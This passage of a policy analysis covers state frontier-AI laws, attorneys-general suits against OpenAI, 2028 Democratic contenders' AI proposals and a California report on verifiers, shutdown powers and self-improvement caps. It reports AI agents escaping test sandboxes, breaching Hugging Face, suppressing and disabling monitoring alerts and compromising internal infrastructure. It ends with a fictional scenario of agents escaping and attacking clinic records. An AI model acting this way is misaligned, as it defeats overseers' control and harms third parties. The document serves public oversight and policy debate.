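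Massachusetts could have its first evaluations done before it has a standard for who is competent to do them, whereas Newsom had agencies start on rules for verifiers before anyone had to hire one. The Massachusetts evaluations would begin on 1 January 2027 for companies that already qualified, but the attorney general would have a year from the law's start to publish qualification standards for evaluators. The state would get information about the models sooner, but the early reports might be poor.

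By early December, Massachusetts's proposed frontier AI rules were still not law. The Senate had attached them to a $575.4 million economic development package, which also included a disputed change to a tax rebate law, and passed it just after midnight on 24 July (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). The House had passed its own version 148 to 2 on 8 July with no frontier AI provisions. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that on 30 July the chambers appointed three senators and three representatives to settle the differences, including Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions. It adds that they were still negotiating on 3 December, when the House's chief negotiator said lawmakers might not finish all 12 of the bills in such talks.

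If they do not agree by 5 January 2027, the bill expires when the session ends. Governor Maura Healey would also have to accept the AI rules, which she left out of her original proposal while trying to attract AI companies to the state. Including the rules in a large spending bill that many members want to pass improves their chances, but members could also give them up to settle a dispute about housing or taxes.

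| Measure | What outsiders check | Who checks | How often | Penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Nothing; the company reports on itself | Nobody outside the company has to | Never | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| California, SB 813 | AI systems whose developers volunteer | Independent verification organizations | When the developer chooses | None for declining | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
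| Illinois, SB 315 | Whether the company complies with its framework and the law | Independent auditor hired by the company | Yearly | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Signed; audits start in 2028 |
| Massachusetts Senate provisions | The models' catastrophic risks, and separately the company's compliance | Independent evaluators and auditors, normally paid by the company | Models at least every 120 days; compliance yearly | No separate fine for the evaluations | In negotiation between the chambers |

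California had the best-known AI laws in the country but was behind Illinois on compulsory audits. The order did not change that, because Newsom only asked for advice on an audit requirement like the one Pritzker had signed into law ten weeks earlier.

### Lawsuits against OpenAI

State attorneys general can act without a new statute, because general laws against deception and dangerous products already apply to AI companies. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, was the first to use these laws against OpenAI, suing the company and Altman personally on 1 June 2026. His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings.

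The original suit was a consumer case that alleged negligence, deceptive trade practices and breaches of product liability law, and sought civil penalties and limits on collecting data from children under 13, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, the motion mentioned by Lau and colleagues. It would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails while the case continued. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as under deliberation.

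If the court granted the motion, Florida would restrain OpenAI more tightly than California or Illinois law does, or than the Massachusetts rules would. But the court may well refuse, because a party seeking a temporary injunction generally has to show that it is likely to win, and the order has to fit the harm in the complaint. Evidence that ChatGPT hurt its users supports changes to ChatGPT much more than it supports controls on models that OpenAI is still building.

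Other attorneys general took up the agent incidents. In early August a group of 15, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, also a Republican, told OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the Hugging Face breach, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Such a letter often precedes a lawsuit, because a company that destroys evidence after receiving one risks penalties in court. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, joined the group, which believed OpenAI had let an experimental model operate without adequate safeguards or oversight, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

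These officials belonged to the party of a president who had told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. They could still defend their position, because a law against deceiving customers applies to every business and is not an AI law. Using such a law also let Republicans act against an AI company without voting for AI regulation.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. At least eight states were already suing the company over ChatGPT's effects on users (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Voters elect California's attorney general separately from the governor, so Newsom could not have ordered or stopped the suit.

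Bonta argues that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and that its practices are a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that endangers the community. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also alleges that the company missed obvious signs of escape in the weeks before the breach. He says OpenAI responded to his subpoenas mostly with public information and blog posts. No court has tested these allegations yet.

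SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the case, because the breach injured nobody. The older laws avoid that problem, but the penalty Bonta seeks under them is $2,500 per violation, which would come to $200,000 for 80 incidents. Courts can count violations differently, though. In California's case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, an appeals court upheld about 241,600 violations, and the penalty came to about $302 million. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices and wants a judge to order changes in how it works, which are more serious threats to the company.

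OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major lab had identified. It has a point, since Anthropic had also disclosed incidents, though far fewer. But the complaint also concerns OpenAI's own statements to the public and the investigators.

### What the companies supported

Bonta's suit came two months after Curi wrote that California was largely "aligned" with the frontier labs it regulates. Her reasons were that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two laws the order accelerated, and that the labs were already working towards the kind of kill switch that interested Newsom.

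OpenAI had come to this position recently. In June, Altman went to Washington to argue against requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model. He wanted Congress to put more money into the Commerce Department's existing tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). On 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, the company called for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted. Shah (2026) linked the move to the company's concern that AI could speed up its own development in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

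The change was smaller than it seemed. Altman's position in June is compatible with Lehane's in September, because a company can accept compulsory tests and still oppose a government veto over releases. OpenAI also took little risk in California. Curi dates the company's shift on the state's bills to the second week of September, after the Legislature had passed SB 813 and when Newsom was about to sign it. By then OpenAI could not have weakened the text, and opposing it would have looked bad.

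Massachusetts is a better test because the proposal there would burden the companies and they could still influence it. Anthropic called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", Ryan reported in August. OpenAI wanted states to follow Illinois instead. Google also disagreed with Anthropic over the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

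Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. The comparison makes the Illinois audit sound stricter than it is, because a car inspector checks against the state's safety standards, while an Illinois auditor checks largely against standards the developer wrote. Fowler is right that evaluating a frontier model takes much more work than auditing paperwork, and few organisations can do it.

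OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that might protect people from the risks lawmakers feared. Rush's amendment does not require companies to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so any delay would have to come from staff spending time with the evaluators. OpenAI has a stronger case for uniform rules, because every state could invent its own tests, and Fowler said that inconsistency "just means confusion". But the Massachusetts evaluations would add to the Illinois audit without contradicting it, and a company could meet both laws by following the stricter one.

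Anthropic's support is harder to interpret. It already lets outsiders test its models, so following the rules would cost it less than it would cost its rivals. The company was also promoting itself in Massachusetts. Finegold made the case for state safeguards at an Axios event, on a stage with Anthropic's logo (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). While lawmakers weighed the rules, Anthropic employees gave more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and political committees (Beale, 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*). That is a modest sum across a state's campaigns, and it doesn't show that anyone changed a vote.

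Still, Anthropic was asking for frequent outside scrutiny, with results its critics could read, which suggests that its interest in safety is more than marketing. But in October it circulated a draft bill in Congress that Hashim judged much weaker than the leading House bill. The company may have thought a weak federal law was the most Republicans would accept. It may also prefer strict rules mainly where they are least likely to apply to the whole country.

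### OpenAI's letter about shutdown tools

The evidence that the labs already wanted a kill switch comes largely from a letter OpenAI sent to House Democrats Greg Casar and California's Doris Matsui. The company disclosed in the letter that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities" for AI systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). Some reports date the letter to 2 September, when news of it came out, but Casar's reply dates it to 31 August (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

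Casar had written to Altman on 10 August to ask about the July incidents and request the logs, the detailed records of what the models did. He told Altman that the answer was "insufficient". OpenAI had not released the logs, and in his view what it did provide revealed serious security errors, including improper isolation of the test environment. OpenAI had already publicly described the shutdown tools it told lawmakers it was building, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

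An automated shutdown could cut the delay while people decide what to do, but it would still need something to detect the problem. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as Bonta later pointed out in his complaint. A shutdown that depends on those alerts could fail when it is most needed.

OpenAI also has no legal duty to build a switch, so it could drop the project, and no outside verifier of the kind Newsom had in mind would check whether the switch worked. The European Union had gone further in a different way. The Next Web notes that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to require a company to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market.

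### Whether the rules were sound or mild

California and the labs were in agreement in September. At least for SB 813, the likelier reason is that the rules require little of the companies, rather than that the state has found rules that work at a reasonable cost. SB 813 is a voluntary scheme, and it had already lost its standards commission when the companies endorsed it.

OpenAI's record shows the same pattern. It opposed SB 1047 and the Massachusetts evaluations, and it supported SB 813 and AB 1405, neither of which requires it to hire anyone. Its positions closely followed how much each measure would burden it, so its endorsement is little evidence of whether a rule is sound. The Illinois law, which OpenAI held up as a model for other states, requires more outside checking than California's laws do.

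Industry opposition doesn't prove that a rule is strong, either. The software trade association BSA opposed SB 813 even though it was voluntary. A system for approving verifiers places almost no burden on AI developers until the state makes them use it.

The best argument that the California laws are sound is that they prepared for such a duty by creating reviewers first, which Massachusetts might not manage to do. A rule that the largest labs accept is also less likely to spend years in court. The two explanations are compatible, since a mild law can be a sensible first step. Whether California's laws were such a step depends on what the state does next. Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts rules suggests that the labs won't necessarily unite against a stricter law. OpenAI had not yet shown that it would accept state-ordered outside tests of its models, and a state-controlled kill switch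 would require more of both companies than anything they had endorsed in September.

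## What the Democratic contenders for 2028 proposed on AI

In August 2026 Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run for president whether they supported Senator Bernie Sanders's call for the heads of AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reported that only one gave a direct answer. None backed a halt, and almost none criticised the idea. About half did not respond, including former vice president Kamala Harris, former transportation secretary Pete Buttigieg and Newsom. Three weeks after the story appeared on 23 August, Harris was calling for AI development to slow down, and Buttigieg had told a national television audience that AI threatened humanity.

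Most of the contenders had already commented on AI. As vice president, Harris gave a speech on its dangers in London in November 2023. Buttigieg published an essay in July 2025 arguing that the country was still underreacting to AI. That November, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut warned that AI could destroy people sooner than they thought unless regulation became a national priority. By December 2025, Representatives Ro Khanna of California and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York were calling for significant regulation and help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, according to Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025).

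Before September 2026, the Democratic contenders' concrete proposals on AI mostly concerned data centres and jobs. Newsom and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois were the main exceptions, because each had signed a safety law for frontier developers. After Coxon's resignation, other contenders began to propose controls on the models themselves. At a private fundraiser that week, Barack Obama urged Democrats thinking of running in 2028 to put AI at the centre of their agendas, according to a Turkish news report by Kalaycı (2026), *Kamala Harris, Yapay Zeka Gelişimini Yavaşlatma Çağrısı Yaptı*.

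### Harris's call to slow down

Harris, who lost the 2024 election to Trump, posted her proposals on X on Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay. According to Kalaycı, she wrote that AI was advancing at an alarming speed and that industry leaders had over the weekend endorsed a responsible slowdown, which the public and many researchers already wanted. She praised AI's progress in fields such as medicine but warned that without sensible safeguards it could escape human control completely. She asked Congress to set up a federal oversight agency and Trump to seek an international treaty.

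That put Harris closer to Sanders than most other contenders were, but still far from him. Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules, according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Harris did not specify how slow development should be or what would end the slowdown. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models eleven days after her post, but it is unclear from her proposal whether that would have been enough.

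On 14 October Harris returned to the subject at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies in Seoul. She said any safeguards would require the involvement of AI developers, and added, "My concern is that the window is shutting", according to The Straits Times' *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (2026). She described three existential dangers: cybersecurity threats, AI-enabled weapons and systems that escape human control. A kill switch mainly addresses the last of these. It does little to stop a government from deliberately building AI weapons, which may be why Harris put more weight on international rules than Newsom did.

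She urged the United States to work with China on such rules despite their rivalry. "There is room for cooperation where our interests are aligned," she said. Altman had also called for international coordination in September. A treaty would need the votes of two thirds of the senators present. It would also need a way to check compliance, which is difficult because satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show what its chips are computing.

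KFBK News Radio's *Kamala Harris Calls For International AI Standards* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the Seoul appearance, also mentions the federal overseer and the treaty. The fuller Reuters account in The Straits Times mentions neither, so both probably come from her September post. Harris said in Seoul that she had not decided whether to run.

Kamala Harris has more experience of federal AI policy than the other contenders. In a 2023 speech in London, she announced an AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department. The institute later tested models that companies agreed to share. President Joe Biden had also ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. A later president would find it much harder to abolish an agency created by Congress.

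### An agency like those for aircraft and reactors

Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, made the most specific proposal for controlling the release of models. The day after Coxon's post, he called for a federal agency like those that regulate nuclear power and aircraft, and for criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification, as Beeton recounts. His five-step plan also included legal liability for AI companies, according to Semafor. He wanted hearings with researchers such as Coxon and whistleblower protection for AI engineers. Whistleblower protection would help the public learn about problems that auditors never see, since employees waiting for shares to vest have a strong reason to keep quiet.

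Khanna's position had changed considerably since August 2024, when he and other California Democrats in Congress urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, a bill that did not require developers to get anyone's permission to release a model.

Buttigieg said on NBC's "Meet the Press" on 13 September that "of course" AI "poses a threat to humanity" and called for federal regulation like that of nuclear energy or aviation. He also said it was extremely dangerous for Congress to do nothing while the White House took no real action. Beeton points out that Buttigieg, who holds no office, has fewer ways than a governor or senator to announce a policy. That may explain why he chose a television interview, though a private citizen can publish a detailed plan just as easily.

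Nuclear power and aviation are popular comparisons for AI regulation, but they imply different rules. An American company needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission before it builds a reactor. An aircraft manufacturer can build a prototype and test it in the air under an experimental certificate, but the Federal Aviation Administration must approve the design before airlines can use it to carry passengers. A nuclear-style agency would decide whether a company could train a model at all, while an aviation-style agency would let the company train and test the model, then decide whether the public could use it. Khanna's plan looks more like aviation because its penalties apply to release. Buttigieg mentioned both industries but didn't choose between them.

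The difference matters because the summer's break-ins happened during testing. Aviation regulators supervise test flights, so an AI agency modeled on them could also set rules for testing, but Congress would have to give it that authority.

Murphy accused AI companies of being "in a blind race to build a death machine first" but thought the problem could "easily be solved" by regulation that let research continue safely. That position separates him from Sanders, but it doesn't include a regulator, a test or a penalty. His claim that the problem is easy to solve is also hard to defend, because Congress could not agree on which department should be in charge.

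Before September he had been scathing about the industry. Asked about Sanders's pause, his office pointed Otterbein and Thompson to a post about a trip to Silicon Valley in which he wrote that "any talk about ethical or moral AI is just whitewash". Pritzker's law relies on safety frameworks that companies write for themselves, which someone who believes that has little reason to trust.

### Pritzker's state law and national agenda

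Pritzker had signed an Illinois law with yearly audits in July. He answered Coxon by demanding "immediate action from the industry and Washington". By 14 September he was asking for federal regulation, according to the headline of Reed (2026), *Pritzker asks feds to regulate AI amid growing concern; Trump not convinced*. On the day of Newsom's order he promoted the Illinois law and mocked Trump's view that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, saying, according to Curi, that Trump was "neither of those things".

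The following week, Pritzker set up an AI cabinet within the Illinois government to explore further regulation, according to *Pritzker establishes AI cabinet amid calls for greater regulation* (Szalinski, 2026). As with Newsom's order, the first step was advisory.

After Democrats won control of the next Congress, Pritzker published a 200-point national agenda for it. CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming* reports that it called for a comprehensive federal framework covering privacy, AI safety and data centres. This breadth helps politically because it offers something both to voters worried about electricity bills and to those worried about superintelligence. The agenda leaves open whether he would make the Illinois audit a national rule or accept something stricter.

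### Data centres and jobs

Ocasio-Cortez focused on data centres. In December 2025 her spokesperson would not say whether she supported a moratorium on new ones. By the following spring she had joined Sanders in proposing one, and she introduced the House version of the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. The bill would stop construction until there were national safeguards for AI. At a congressional hearing she held up jars of brown water from Morgan County, Georgia, where Meta had built a data centre, according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026). When Trump said that only communities that wanted to be "backwards and poor" would resist data centres, she suggested putting one in Mar-a-Lago, his Florida club.

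Khanna introduced a resolution for a data centre bill of rights. *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) presents the two measures as competing visions. Khanna's resolution would give communities protections while letting construction continue, though he had also expressed some support for a pause. House resolutions usually state a position without becoming law, so this one would not by itself stop a developer or lower anyone's bills.

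The two could draw on strong public opposition to data centres. Cohen cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans, including majorities of Republicans, opposed building them, and a projection that they will use between 9.5% and 15.3% of the country's electricity by 2030. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Where the candidates stand on AI* that 42% of registered voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on Election Day called limiting data centre construction very important or the most important issue to them.

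These numbers do not necessarily show support for a national moratorium. A Fox News poll that Otterbein and Thompson cite found that 70% opposed a data centre in their own community, but many of those people might accept one in another state. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona's position fits that result best. His spokesperson said there should be "no data centers in communities that don't want them".

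Other contenders looked for ways to be tough on data centres without stopping them. Senators Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and Cory Booker of New Jersey supported a bill to make data centres pay their own energy costs. Pritzker revoked data centres' tax breaks in Illinois, and Governor Josh Shapiro's administration in Pennsylvania attacked "irresponsible" projects. Otterbein and Thompson call both governors' moves stark reversals.

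Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came nearest to criticising Sanders. "A pause is fine — but then what?" he asked. He wanted to use the time to plan for the country's energy needs, with faster permits and technology companies paying for upgrades. His question was a good one, but cheaper electricity would not address Sanders's concern about machines that people cannot control.

A moratorium on data centres also divides Democrats from some of their allies. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that union leaders who met in June wanted politicians to protect workers from AI, but many of them opposed the moratorium, which would cost construction workers jobs. Chrissy Lynch, head of the Massachusetts branch of the AFL-CIO union federation, called Newsom's earlier order on AI and work "not helpful" because it produced more research when workers needed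 action.

Kelly had offered the unions a more concrete plan in September 2025, under which AI companies would pay into a fund for retraining workers and building infrastructure. It rests on the idea that the AI industry should share its profits, and the fund would work whether or not AI models were dangerous. Kelly and Van Hollen were also among the contenders who commented on AI safety after Coxon's post.

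### The positions side by side

The table sets out what each contender had proposed by early December 2026. An empty cell means a lack of evidence, not opposition.

| Contender | Slow or stop development | Create a federal regulator | Require outside testing | Allow forced shutdown | Restrict data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom | | Wants federal regulation; no agency named | Sought advice on requiring verifiers | Sought advice on requiring a kill switch | |
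| Harris | Slow it down | Yes | | | |
| Pritzker | | Wants a federal framework; no agency named | Yearly audit of compliance, under Illinois law | | Ended state tax breaks |
| Buttigieg | | Regulation like that of nuclear energy or aviation | | | |
| Murphy | Let research continue under regulation | Wants a regulatory system; no agency named | | | |
| Khanna | | Yes | Certification before release | | Community protections; some support for a pause |
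| Ocasio-Cortez | | Wants significant regulation; no agency named | | | Stop new construction |
| Kelly | | | | | None where communities object |
| Booker and Van Hollen | | | | | Make them pay their own energy costs |
| Shapiro | | | | | Opposes "irresponsible" projects |
| Emanuel | Open to a pause with a plan | | | | Make technology companies pay for upgrades |
| Moore, Ossoff and Slotkin | | | | | |

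The last row covers Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia and Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan. Stokel-Walker's list of five leading Democrats consists of Ossoff, Newsom, Ocasio-Cortez, Harris and Buttigieg. It omits Khanna and Pritzker, although their proposals for AI models are more specific than Buttigieg's.

Newsom stands out in the column on forced shutdown. His order made headlines for its kill switch, while the other contenders did not build their proposals around one. The agencies Khanna and Buttigieg proposed might still be able to order a shutdown if they had the same power as aviation regulators, who can ground aircraft they have already approved, as they did with Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019. Lieu and Moran's bill would let Homeland Security order a shutdown.

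### One new model under each plan

Suppose a company in San Francisco finishes training a model that is much better at hacking than its predecessors. During a test, the model breaks out of its isolated environment and enters another firm's server. The engineers close the security gap and plan to release the model in six weeks.

Under Khanna's plan, the developer could not release the model without a certificate and would risk criminal penalties if it did. The escape would presumably count against the application, and the agency might demand more tests or refuse the certificate. The certificate requirement would not protect the server's owner, because the break-in happened before release. Khanna's liability rules might at least make the developer pay for the damage.

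If Congress copied the Illinois law, the company could release the model on schedule. An auditor would check within the next year whether the company had followed its own framework, but by then millions of people might be using the model. The auditor could report the escape as a failure if the framework promised an isolated test environment, but the company might pass if it promised only "reasonable precautions".

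The measures Newsom sought advice on would fall between these two. A verifier working inside the lab might learn of the escape within days, the company would have to report it to the state, and someone outside would have checked that the shutoff worked. But the order did not ask about a licence, so the company could still release the model unless a new law gave the state power to stop it.

Under Harris's slowdown, the company might not have built the model yet, or it might have finished the model and then had to wait. Her treaty would matter most to the company's managers if they feared a Chinese rival, since they would lose less by waiting if the rival faced the same limit. Buttigieg's plan could stop the company before training if he followed the nuclear example, or before release if he followed aviation. Murphy would allow the research, but his proposal does not settle whether the company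 could sell the result.

Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium would not affect this model if the company had trained it in an existing data centre. It might delay the next model, which could need more chips than existing buildings can hold. Kelly's rule might move the new building to a town more willing to accept it, and Booker and Van Hollen's bill would make the building more expensive to run. None of these proposals would give anyone a reason to examine what the model did in the test.

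### Licences or audits

The main choice is whether a company should need permission before it releases a model or face checks afterwards. The answer depends largely on how much damage a model could do before anyone noticed. If the company can repair the harm from a bad release, such as a chatbot's poor advice, an audit is enough and a licence mostly adds delay. If the first bad release could shut down hospitals or power grids, an audit ten months later is of little use. The case for requiring permission is even clearer for models that people can download.

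A licence would also give a president more power over companies he dislikes, which was already the complaint about Trump's treatment of Anthropic. Published criteria and a right to appeal in court would limit the danger, but Khanna's short plan did not specify either. An audit that leaves the release decision with the company avoids this problem, but it relies on the company's judgement under commercial pressure.

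Vice President JD Vance, a leading Republican possibility for 2028, raised another objection in September. According to Stokel-Walker, he said AI companies' requests for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse" and worries that heavy rules let large firms shut out smaller competitors. This argument is strongest against licences, since a start-up may not survive months of paperwork, but Congress could exempt small companies, as SB 53 does.

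A licence also requires competent testers. Khanna called for certification but did not say who would carry out the tests. AI developers know far more about their models than government officials do, so a new agency's staff would be tempted to rely on them. The Federal Aviation Administration had relied on Boeing in the same way, letting its employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and regulators grounded the plane only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

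## What followed from the order by December 2026

On 23 September Newsom named four outside experts to advise the agency that had to answer the order's questions. Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, had run the White House science office under President Biden. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies the governance of new technology, had been a senior adviser to the federal AI Safety Institute. Jason Goldman had led products at Google and Twitter before becoming the first White House chief digital officer. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University works on AI alignment and the design of legal and regulatory systems.

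According to the Governor of California, the four were to help shape the recommendations and consult technical researchers working on AI safety. Judging by the jobs listed in the announcement, none of them worked for an AI developer. That avoided an obvious conflict of interest, but they had to rely on others for engineering questions, such as whether a shutdown would work reliably. In 2019, Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, had proposed that governments license private regulators for AI. California's verification organizations closely resemble that idea.

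### The November report

The Government Operations Agency published its 85-page report on 18 November, two days late. The report recommended new duties in every area Newsom had asked about. It also went beyond his questions by proposing that the state write the baseline standards itself and have the power to order a shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement. The recommendations were advice to lawmakers and did not change any company's legal duties.

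| Subject | California law in December 2026 | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Large developers write their own frameworks | The state sets a baseline for all AI developers |
| Outside checks | Voluntary | Compulsory, through training, development and deployment |
| Verifiers | The state will designate them | The state licenses them and can revoke a licence |
| Critical incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 48 hours, with more kinds of incident covered |
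| Shutdown | No duty | Large developers show they can do it; the state can order it |
| Recursive self-improvement | No limit | The state can cap it |

The first row is a change from September, when the order raised the possibility of letting each verification organization decide which standards were adequate. Verifiers compete for clients, so one with lenient standards might have attracted the companies that most needed strict ones. A common baseline removes the incentive to be lenient, but state officials will have to understand frontier models well enough to write it and keep it current. According to Lost Coast Outpost, the state's standards would refer to national and international ones, which would save some of the work.

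*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the baseline as covering all AI developers. That addresses Newsom's 2024 complaint that rules for the largest models miss dangerous small ones. It also creates a problem that SB 53 avoided with its revenue threshold, because a standard that a five-person start-up can meet may require very little of OpenAI, while one written for OpenAI could put the start-up out of business. Lawmakers could avoid this by basing the requirements on what a model can do.

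The agency also recommended that the state consider assigning evaluations to verifiers instead of letting AI companies hire their own. There is good evidence for this from pollution auditing. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them from a central fund. Those auditors reported much more truthfully than auditors the factories had chosen, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers also had some readings checked a second time, so assignment alone may not explain the whole improvement. California would need to copy the checks too, and it has far fewer qualified people to assign.

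The 48-hour limit for reporting incidents is stricter than the 72 hours in SB 1047 but looser than SB 53's 24-hour rule for imminent threats. Under SB 53, the limit runs from when the company discovers an incident, so a shorter one would have made no difference to the intrusions by Claude models that Anthropic overlooked from April to July. It would help when a company knows about a problem but its lawyers want two more weeks before reporting it.

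Two days after a break-in, companies often don't yet understand what happened. The European Union's cybersecurity rules therefore require a short early warning and then a full report within about a month, and California could do the same. The emergency office would also need more staff. If Attorney General Rob Bonta is right that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a broad definition of what must be reported could bring the office dozens of reports from one company.

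Requiring large developers to demonstrate that they can shut down a model is more useful than asking them to promise it. But a drill in which all the company's systems work normally would not cover every situation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models in the Hugging Face incident also compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure. To test for that, the verifier would have to check whether engineers could still stop the model after it had interfered with the tools they use to control it.

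### The cap on self-improvement

The agency proposed two measures on recursive self-improvement, which the order did not cover but Amodei had made central to his case for a slowdown. Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the government could limit the use of AI to design AI.

The disclosure would have to come first, because officials cannot sensibly cap what they cannot measure. Computing power is a reasonable starting point, since companies track it closely for their own budgets, but it is an incomplete measure. If a developer's AI researchers became twice as efficient, the company could double their output without using more computing power, and so without breaking a cap.

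Defining the limit is even harder. If the cap covered only work done without human input, a company could keep one engineer to approve everything the model proposed and argue that the cap did not apply. A useful rule would have to depend on whether that engineer understood the changes and had time to reject them.

Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal think tank LawAI, praised the report for including a ban on recursive self-improvement. The governor's summary describes an "authority to cap", which is weaker than a ban because it has no effect until an official uses it, probably over the objections of some of California's most valuable companies.

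The agency also made two smaller recommendations. SB 53 protects employees who report certain risks, and the agency wants to protect contractors and former employees too. This would matter to people like Jacob Coxon, who had already resigned when he posted his warning. The agency also wants a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to auditors, which would fund CalCompute, the public computing cluster planned under SB 53 for AI research and safety testing. The surcharge may not buy much computing power. If companies spent $100 million a year on audits, a 20% surcharge would raise $20 million, enough for several hundred of the most advanced AI chips, while frontier developers use hundreds of thousands.

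### How a state shutdown order would work

Under the November report, the company would build and operate the kill switch. The state could order the company to use it but could not operate it directly. Lost Coast Outpost describes the state's power as meant for cases where a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

Bullock also praised the report's detailed guidance on shutdown authority, but guidance doesn't bind the Legislature. A bill will have to name the person who can order a shutdown. The Office of Emergency Services is a natural candidate because it already receives incident reports and responds to disasters at any hour, though it has little experience judging AI models. The Government Operations Agency will license the verifiers and should know more about the technology, but it mostly runs purchasing and personnel. Lawmakers could instead make the attorney general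 ask a judge for each order. This option protects companies best but is the slowest, although judges can issue temporary orders within hours.

The official also needs a legal standard more precise than "dangerous", since almost any capable model is dangerous in some people's hands. California's general procedure for emergency orders requires an immediate danger to public health, safety or welfare, and limits the agency to what is necessary to prevent it. An agent disabling a hospital's computers would clearly justify a shutdown under that standard. The Hugging Face breach is less clear, because it injured nobody and OpenAI had no reason to refuse to stop its own test.

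An order to the developer may not be enough to switch off every copy of a model, because Amazon and Google run copies of Claude on their own cloud services, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's models. The law would have to bind these companies too, or require developers to keep a contractual right to switch off hosted copies.

The company would normally get a hearing after the shutdown. The US Constitution generally guarantees a hearing before the government takes someone's property or business, but the courts make an exception for emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors close a dangerous strip mine immediately, because the owner could get a prompt hearing afterwards.

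California's emergency procedure follows the same pattern. Before issuing an order, an agency must hear from the company if practicable, and a phone call can be enough. The agency must explain its decision in writing and start a full proceeding within ten days. The company can go straight to court, where a judge must hold a hearing within 15 days and can suspend the order if the evidence doesn't support it. Agencies can use this procedure only if they have adopted it by regulation, and lawmakers might prefer to write a faster one for AI.

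### A shutdown hour by hour

In a hypothetical case, the Legislature has adopted the recommendations, given the decision to the Office of Emergency Services and kept the general emergency procedure. Halden, a fictional company in Oakland, has a model with 30 million users. At 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, several agents in an internal test escape through a supplier's server and start locking a clinic chain's records.

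Engineers notice at 6 a.m. and stop the test. The attack continues, because the agents have set up programs on outside machines that call Halden's public model through stolen customer accounts. The engineers block those accounts, but the programs switch to other stolen accounts. The verifier working in Halden's office thinks that only suspending the public model will end the attack. Halden's managers refuse, because they expect to find all the stolen accounts by evening and don't want to cut off 30 million people to protect one chain of clinics.

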